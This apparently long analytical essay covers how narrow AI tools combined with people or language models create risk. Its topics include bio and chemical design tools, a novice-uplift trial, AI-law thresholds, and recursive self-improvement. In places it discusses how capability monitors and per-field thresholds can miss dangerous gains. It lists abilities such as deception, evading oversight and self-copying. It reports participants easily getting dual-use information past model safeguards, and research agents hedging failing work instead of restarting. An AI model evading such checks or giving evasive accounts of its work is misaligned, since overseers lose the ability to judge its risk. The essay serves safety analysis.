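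The paper prompted calls to the company from the White House, the FBI and several arms-control bodies. Ekins later listed ten recommendations, including ethical training for computing students, limits on access to models, and keeping a human in the loop. Experts advising the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, still cited the study in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They noted that some companies offer tools for planning chemical synthesis with little or no check on who uses them. They recommended that the OPCW keep a list of these companies and talk to them about the risks.

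### What biological design tools require of their users

Specialist tools have since multiplied, especially in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Some propose new proteins. Others, such as the genomic model Evo 2, learned patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text.

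The number of tools is a poor measure of danger because most of them do ordinary science. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, carried out with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The assessors rated 13 "Red", their label for high concern. Developers can also limit a tool through its training data, as Evo 2's developers did when they designed its data to exclude the genomes of viruses known to infect humans.

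Turning a design into harm takes more work in biology than in computer intrusion. An AI can find a weakness in a network, write code to exploit it and run that code, all on a computer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a biological design does nothing until someone obtains materials and equipment and gets the laboratory work right. Claude Mythos Preview could carry out an attack itself once people had given it a target, but someone using a protein model still has to do most of the work.

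Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. The OPCW's experts say that the need for such knowledge, along with limited access to ingredients, equipment and supply chains, has historically held back the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals. These barriers are separate from design, so a better design tool would not remove them.

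The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, interviewed experts for *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The experts expected general AI systems to reduce the expertise that people need for advanced biological work by giving instructions, helping with problems, choosing tools or operating those tools without help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) notes that AI agents can already use bioinformatics software on their own, and that general models do well on biological research tasks when they have the right tools.

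The combination the commenter feared in 2014 then has three parts: a specialist tool that supplies the design, a language model that supplies some of the general ability, and a person who supplies the intention and does the laboratory work. This matters because the original argument assumed that the person brought the general ability, and many people who might mean harm know no biology.

Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and the company's machines carry out the experiment. The OPCW's experts cite a count of 15 organisations that offer this. In self-driving laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment. The experts expect such services to reduce the need for hands-on skill and to make monitoring harder, since customers don't need to buy chemicals or equipment. They say that automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research, and that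 cost and safety concerns make their future hard to predict.

### A trial with 153 novices

Two studies from 2026 measured how much language models help people who know little biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on work done entirely on a computer. They answered difficult questions or solved longer problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scores from experts who had used only the internet were available for four of the tests, and the novices with language models beat those experts on three.

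On these tasks, the language models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the person sometimes limited the result. The 2014 argument rests on the opposite assumption, that a user with a powerful tool is more capable than the tool alone.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the rest the internet without AI. For eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use language models.

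Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, this result is compatible with almost any effect, from a large drop in the odds of success to a large increase. The researchers had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

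The researchers therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks after seeing the results. The pooled data suggested that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the chain model, a gain of that size at each of three independent steps would make success about 2.7 times as likely overall, but the researchers' estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.3 times. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with language models succeeded more often (69% compared with 55%) and about six days sooner than people without them. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

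In the trial, hands-on skill was less of an obstacle for the novices than the researchers had expected, at least for growing cells. People usually learn this skill from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells using online sources. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense if watching someone is the best way to learn a manual technique.

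Inaccurate information was a bigger problem in the DNA assembly task, where the language models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models asked for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. That would also explain why people who used the models more did no better. An expert could have caught some of the errors, so part of the general ability a person brings to a tool is recognising when it has failed.

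The trial mostly did not test planning. The researchers had already set up and stocked the laboratory and divided the work into tasks. Participants had to choose the right materials from a long list and decide how to divide their time, but they did not have to obtain anything or combine the tasks into a single project. Those two steps are the parts of a real attempt that most resemble Columbus's expedition. The trial doesn't show how much a language model would help with them, or how many more people would have failed if they had been included.

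The trial used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving about three-quarters of the way through, and leading models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models specialised in biology make fewer mistakes with sequences and protocols. The trial is much better evidence of a gap between computer tests and laboratory work than of the worst case. Zhang and colleagues gave novices models of the same generation and found a fourfold gain on computer tests. The size of that gap for the models of late 2026 is unknown.

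### Rules that turn on generality

Some laws use a system's generality to judge how much oversight it needs. The European Union's AI Act (2024) calls a model general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that supply such models have to document them, and those that supply the most powerful ones also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather doesn't count, however much computing went into it.

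A model that only proposes proteins would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. The Act also exempts AI that people develop and use solely for scientific research. These rules suit a danger that comes from breadth, such as an AI that millions of people can ask about anything. They are poorly suited to the tool-plus-person argument, in which a narrow model can be dangerous when someone with broad abilities uses it.

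In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in 2025, required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) mentions this order and argues that policy should concentrate on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. It also calls for clearer accounts of how AI would add to the risk of physical harm, and better experiments to test those accounts.

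Regulating specialist tools has its own difficulties. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* doubts that the amount of computing is a good guide to how dangerous a biological tool is. Voluntary promises are also less likely to work than they are for the leading language models, because biological tools come from many research groups in many countries rather than a handful of companies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, is developing a system of managed access, in which a model's risk tier would determine how people could use it. Legitimate researchers could still use the most worrying tools, but the system couldn't recall a model that anyone had already downloaded.

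Governments can also act at a later step, when someone orders the DNA needed to make a pathogen. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes, warned that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens. It called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Earlier that year, the president had ordered officials to revise the existing screening rules. Screening has the advantage that it doesn't depend on whether the design came from a narrow tool, a chatbot or a textbook.

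A general model that operates specialist tools gives regulators another place to intervene. The company that runs it can refuse or report a request, even if the specialist tool has no safeguards. That works only if the user needs the general model and can't get an equivalent without such controls. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of their participants had little trouble getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

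### Narrow AI as a defence

A commenter in the thread thought that a good long-term future required general intelligence of some kind. Armstrong replied by asking why, if a narrow AI could kill everyone, another narrow AI couldn't stop all competing AIs. If narrow systems could provide that protection, nobody would have to build a dangerous general one.

The commenter found it hard to imagine an AI that could stop every rival but had no other dangerous use. Such a system would also work as a weapon against another country's technological infrastructure, or the whole world's. The group that built it would struggle to keep it from governments and terrorists, and once it existed, others would race to build countermeasures and stronger attacking AIs. The commenter accepted that it might at least buy some time for safer approaches.

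This reply is persuasive about an AI that must stop *every* rival, because it would have to break into or disable other people's computers. Less ambitious protection doesn't have to do that. The OPCW's experts describe AI that identifies chemicals from their spectra, combines readings from several sensors, and looks for inconsistencies in countries' declarations. An attacker would gain little from stealing a program that spots errors in a declaration.

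Some defensive tools can also be used as weapons, though. The toxicity predictor in the drug-discovery exercise was meant to protect patients, and the researchers reversed its purpose by changing what the model rewarded. The same experts expect AI to help the OPCW anticipate new toxic chemicals, but a good list of future threats would also interest an attacker. Programs that recognise known dangers are easier to share safely than programs that search for unknown ones.

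Defensive tools also need people with the authority to act. A sensor that detects a poison helps only if someone evacuates the building, and a program that flags a suspicious declaration helps only if inspectors follow it up. Defenders often have these people already, in police forces, hospitals and inspectorates, whereas a lone attacker has to supply everything outside the tool's specialty. This favours the defence when the harm requires a long series of physical steps. Defenders have less of an advantage against computer intrusion, because an attacker needs fewer people and can choose which weakness to exploit.

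### When a human in the loop helps

A reader of Armstrong's post about the drug-designing program argued the opposite, that narrow AI is safer than general AI because a human in the middle can control what it produces. Ekins's recommendation to keep a human in the loop relies on the same idea. So does some safety research that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, in which researchers are trying to separate the ability to predict from the ability to act, so that they can build systems that pursue no goals and use them to help oversee untrusted AI agents.

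The same report lists abilities that an AI would probably need before people lost control of it, including planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, understanding what others believe, and copying itself to new computers. A protein model has none of these abilities, but its user has nearly all of them, and in this respect the commenter of 2014 was right that the person completes the system. But people have limitations that software lacks. They need sleep, fear prison, have acquaintances who may notice something, and can change their minds.

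Whether the person makes the system safer depends on where the danger comes from. A well-meaning user can guard against a tool's mistakes or badly chosen goal if they understand the output well enough to object and have time to do so. The operators of the drug-designing program didn't stop it because they lacked both the understanding and the time. Novices who can't recognise a wrong answer, like some of those in the laboratory trial, would also be a weak safeguard against a tool's errors.

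If the user means harm, keeping that user in the loop provides no protection, and safety depends on the other people whose help the project needs, such as suppliers, laboratory staff or colleagues. If five such people each independently have a 30% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 83%. If automation replaces three of them, that chance falls to 51%.

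Automated laboratories could therefore help a malicious user by supplying skill the user lacks and by doing work that would otherwise involve people who might become suspicious. For this reason, the OPCW's experts emphasize controls within the services themselves, such as confirming each customer's identity, recording requests, and checking each job before the machines start.

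## Sudden gains in breadth, and AI whose skill is building AI

Most safeguards, including customer checks at an automated laboratory, rely on the AI having gained no abilities since it was last tested. In *Another type of intelligence explosion*, Armstrong described two ways an AI's abilities might suddenly change.

A gain of aptitude happens when a system suddenly gets much better at what it already does, surpassing every human. This is the traditional picture of an intelligence explosion, and Armstrong thought people could perhaps prepare for it by tracking the system's ability in its own field. A gain of function happens when a system that is already superhuman in one field suddenly gains ability in others. That tracking would miss this, and tests in the other fields might show a very bad score becoming a fairly bad one, which rarely worries people. Armstrong wrote that we can't ignore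 such small gains.

### Small changes on a test

Armstrong's warning is strongest if the first units of general ability add the most power. In the weak-link model with narrow ability fixed at 100, suppose a monitor raises an alarm when general ability reaches 50, the level of an average person. As general ability climbs from 1 to 49, power rises from 2 to about 66 without triggering the alarm. That is about two-thirds of the power the system would have at full breadth, when general ability and power are both 100. Going from 1 to 5 in general ability adds 7.5 to power, while going from 50 to 54 adds 3.5.

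In the chain model, the first units of general intelligence add almost nothing, so a narrowly superhuman AI with little of it would be harmless for a long time. The valuable gains come near the threshold, for example when the reliability of each step rises from 90% to 95%. That change is easy to miss. If a developer gave the old and new versions of a system a 100-question test of single steps, luck alone would produce a difference of five points or more about one time in five. With 400 questions each, it would do so less than one time in a hundred.

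The two models differ on where the danger lies, and nobody knows which better describes real systems. Under either model, a very important change can look small on a test. Most small changes in test results don't matter, so the important ones are harder to pick out.

### Whether breadth would arrive suddenly

One reader of Armstrong's post thought the idea was just part of the familiar point that many kinds of mind are possible and nobody knows which might improve explosively. A specialist that gains breadth is also on its way to becoming a general AI. But it could do harm well before it matched humans in all areas, which is the sign that people worried about general AI mostly look for.

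Another reader doubted that the jump would happen, arguing that a program that translates a thousand languages will not suddenly learn to build nuclear weapons to maximise the number of pages it translates. A third thought this depended on whether a narrow system becomes general through a hundred gradual improvements or a single lucky one. This reader imagined replacing the system's one obsessive goal with the goal of understanding everything and using that understanding to improve itself.

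A new goal would not broaden a specialist, which would still have only its old data to learn from. It might do more for a system that had already learned from a large part of human writing, but that system would already be broad, so the new goal would change how it uses its breadth.

Language models have mostly gained breadth gradually, though not slowly, over years of larger training runs and in full view of the public. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to more than half in six months, which could look sudden to someone who tested once a year.

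A specialist can gain breadth much faster if someone connects it to a language model, which is the most realistic gain of function today. Writing the software that joins them might take an afternoon. Neither system's own abilities change, so separate tests would give the same results as before, and a developer would find the new breadth only by testing the combined system.

### Training that spreads

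Training could also produce a gain of function if practice in one field improved a model's abilities in unrelated fields. A developer trying to improve a model's programming might then improve its skill at strategy as well.

One known case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers starts behaving badly in general (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). In one of their experiments, an AI agent found that training a model only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect, but that result needs checking because it comes from a paper that an expert rejected. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change how a model behaves on subjects the training never touched, though a model that gives bad advice on those subjects has not learned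 anything new about them.

Evidence about abilities suggests limited spread. Kirgis and colleagues note that language models still fall short on SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions, despite reaching the top of much harder tests in software engineering. They also cite an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers had leading models play a complex board game 30 times, with a place to write down what they had learned. The models did not improve. This comes close to directly testing whether models can learn a new field from experience, and years of training in programming had evidently not given them that ability. Neither example measures the effect of a particular course of training, though, so some spread could still have occurred.

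### Simple tests in many fields

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested borrowing unit testing from software, where programmers run many small automatic checks on the parts of a program. Developers would write a simple test and a harder one for each of many fields, and every AI would take all of them from time to time. Narrow systems would normally fail even the simple tests outside their field, so a pass would be a warning. The reader also proposed watching for sudden jumps in a system's own field, to catch gains in aptitude.

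This is a good proposal for specialized models. A protein model that began answering questions about bookkeeping would be alarming, and the test would take almost no effort to run. The proposal works less well for language models, which have passed simple tests in nearly every field for years. Developers would need harder tests for these models that measure how advanced each ability is.

Harder tests bring back the problem of small changes. To notice small changes, a developer has to accept false alarms. If a model takes 50 tests and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Repeating any test that raises an alarm would help, since two false alarms in a row on the same test would be rare.

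Combining the results into one score would hide what Armstrong was worried about. When someone asked him how to measure a gain of aptitude, he mentioned computable versions of the measure that AIXI maximises. That measure averages over a huge range of environments, so learning to manage a small budget would barely raise a superhuman AI chemist's score.

The proposal also leaves out tests of how well an AI combines knowledge from different fields. Columbus could have passed a test on ships and a test on courtiers and still planned the expedition badly. A better set of tests would include some projects that draw on several fields at once, with a limited budget and information that turns out to be wrong. These projects take far longer to write and mark than a quiz.

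### Thresholds set field by field

In 2026 the leading developers test for a short list of dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, computer intrusion, and AI that improves AI. Anthropic also assesses biological and chemical weapons separately from automated AI research.

This approach suits gains in aptitude. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, and it restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the training work analysed in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% in the following week, and the amount they gave to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop.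 The threshold therefore slowed work on one model, while research as a whole continued at nearly the same scale with models that had not crossed it.

Separate thresholds for each capability work less well when the danger comes from a combination of them. Suppose two models have the same 80% chance of getting through a network's defences, but the first gets 50% of ordinary steps right and the second gets 95%. If an attack also needs ten ordinary steps to go right, the first model succeeds less than one time in a thousand and the second nearly half the time. Both would fall on the same side of a threshold based on intrusion puzzles.

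A threshold based on whole attacks would separate them. AISI's 32-step simulation partly does this, because a model has to keep track of a long plan to finish it, but the steps all take place on a computer network. An attack that also required deceiving a supplier, hiring someone and moving money would span several fields, so a team testing only one would have no reason to simulate it.

A model could also stay just below several thresholds at once. If a developer raises an alarm only when a model has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in a single field, a model with a 40% chance in each of three fields would not trigger it. If that model could try all three and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78%. Real attempts would share some causes of failure, which lowers this figure, but checking each field separately would still understate the total risk.

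The level of a threshold also matters. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a survey of how staff used the models, partly for its sample size and framing, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Waiting for full automation before worrying is therefore a mistake, as is waiting for a specialist AI to match people at everything.

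### An intelligence that makes other intelligences

Most narrow skills don't broaden a system's abilities, but skill at building AI might. A participant in the 2014 thread asked about an intelligence that specialises in creating other specialised intelligences. The participant imagined it making many single-minded systems, each more efficient than a general intelligence, while being terrible at deciding which ones to make, and thought a horde of these would be harder to resist than a single one. Armstrong replied that this was very unclear, since people's politics seemed to predict their opinions about competing intelligences.

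Armstrong had already doubted that programming skill could replace general understanding in this way, and AI companies are now close to testing whether he was right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

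OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every working day of its research staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, and doesn't mean that each researcher has three replacements. A day an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as a day that leads to a discovery.

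OpenAI's other figures suggest that breadth is still the weak part. Among tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence and the code for the next project may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also states that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system.

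On 17 September, Anthropic published its own ratings of its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

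IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic produced the rating. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. These models might rate work done by a model too highly, or rely on exaggerated internal messages. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to its own employees'. Those evaluators could check for both errors.

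The rise from under 1% to 26% may also overstate how quickly Claude improved. If many tasks were just below the threshold between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. About two-thirds of the work was at AL3 in August. Either much of that work will soon reach AL4 too, or it consists of the tasks where close human direction matters most.

### Two research projects without the researchers

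Independent tests are valuable because companies have an interest in how their own figures look. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. They had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then marked the result as a conference reviewer would.

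The agents did all the engineering, with human help for one software bug and some logistics. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents rejected those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their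 credit unspent.

Automatic reviewers gave the agents many of the objections that the human experts later raised, and the agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents had enough information to see that the project was failing, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model spent all its credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Like the first agent, it produced no new contribution, but it found realistic data, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

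Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company limits that model's abilities in AI research, and GPT-6 Astra has come out since. But the failures are specific and appeared with two different models, so they are unlikely to be bad luck.

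### Whether the feedback is strong enough

AI could improve AI research without causing runaway progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when progress would run away. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Better algorithms increase models' capability, C, and more capable models help to find better algorithms.

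The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. With the number of human researchers and the amount of computing held constant, progress in algorithms speeds itself up if:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Ȧ is the rate at which algorithms improve. The first term measures how existing progress directly affects new progress. In industries from farming to computer chips it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term measures the feedback loop through AI. Suppose the first term is 0.4, and algorithms that are 1% more efficient make models 0.5% more capable. Then, for the two terms to add up to more than 1, a 1% gain in capability has to speed up the discovery of better algorithms by more than 1.2%.

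Using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the gain per point has been rising.

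A loop below the critical strength can still matter a great deal. If its strength is proportional to the productivity gain, a 9% gain gives a loop about 0.6 as strong as the critical level. Each improvement would then lead to another 0.6 as large, then 0.36, and so on, adding up to 2.5 times the original gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up. For example, after the first follow-on improvement, the total is 1.9 times the original gain for a loop of strength 0.9 and 2.1 times for a loop of strength 1.1. A monitor would struggle to tell them apart so early, even though only the weaker loop eventually dies out.

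The loop in which AI improves AI needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that affect the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. Progress would then concentrate on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Broad abilities might lag if they depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. The resulting system would be much better at improving algorithms than at most other work, and its improvements would widen that gap.

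Such a spurt could also end quickly, either because the parts of training that AI can't improve come to make up most of the cost or because the parts it can improve are already near their natural limits.

Other researchers disagree about how far the loop would run. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. This resembles Armstrong's combination of one overwhelming skill and a little breadth, although a simulation of the economy is weak evidence about whether any single system would be dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that infinite growth is harder to reach than such models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have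 to shrink towards zero. If every new model takes months to train and test, growth can be extremely fast but never infinite.

Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), list reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power and abilities that are useful only for research. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these reasons and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

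### How much poor judgement limits the skill

People already supply the judgement that AI lacks in the work companies give it, so the loop of AI improving AI can speed up before any AI has good judgement of its own. People then become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how checking code became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it. *Lossy self-improvement*, on the AI research blog Interconnects, predicts more such friction, with repetition and waste growing as companies add agents.

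Judgement may be improving too. Anthropic compared the next steps that its models and its researchers chose during research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model chose better than the researchers 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the two rejected papers unless the skills differ. An agent may pick a good next experiment but fail to notice that the project should stop. Anthropic still counted choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends as human strengths.

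How much this limits AI development depends on how much of that work is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues do not know the answer, but they note that agents have beaten human experts at several tasks with a fixed score to improve, such as training a small language model faster. If most progress comes from thousands of improvements like that, poor judgement will hardly slow it. But if progress depends on a few ideas that nobody can score in advance, a system with the abilities they measured would need people to choose its direction.

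Developers might be able to close the gap by training agents with feedback from a reviewer that reliably recognises good research. The agents' own reviewers kept rejecting weak papers, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

A faster loop would also make tests for every other danger less reliable. If AI doubled the pace of progress, a developer that tested its models every six months would see as much change between tests as it used to see in a year. A system could go from clumsy to competent in a new field between tests.
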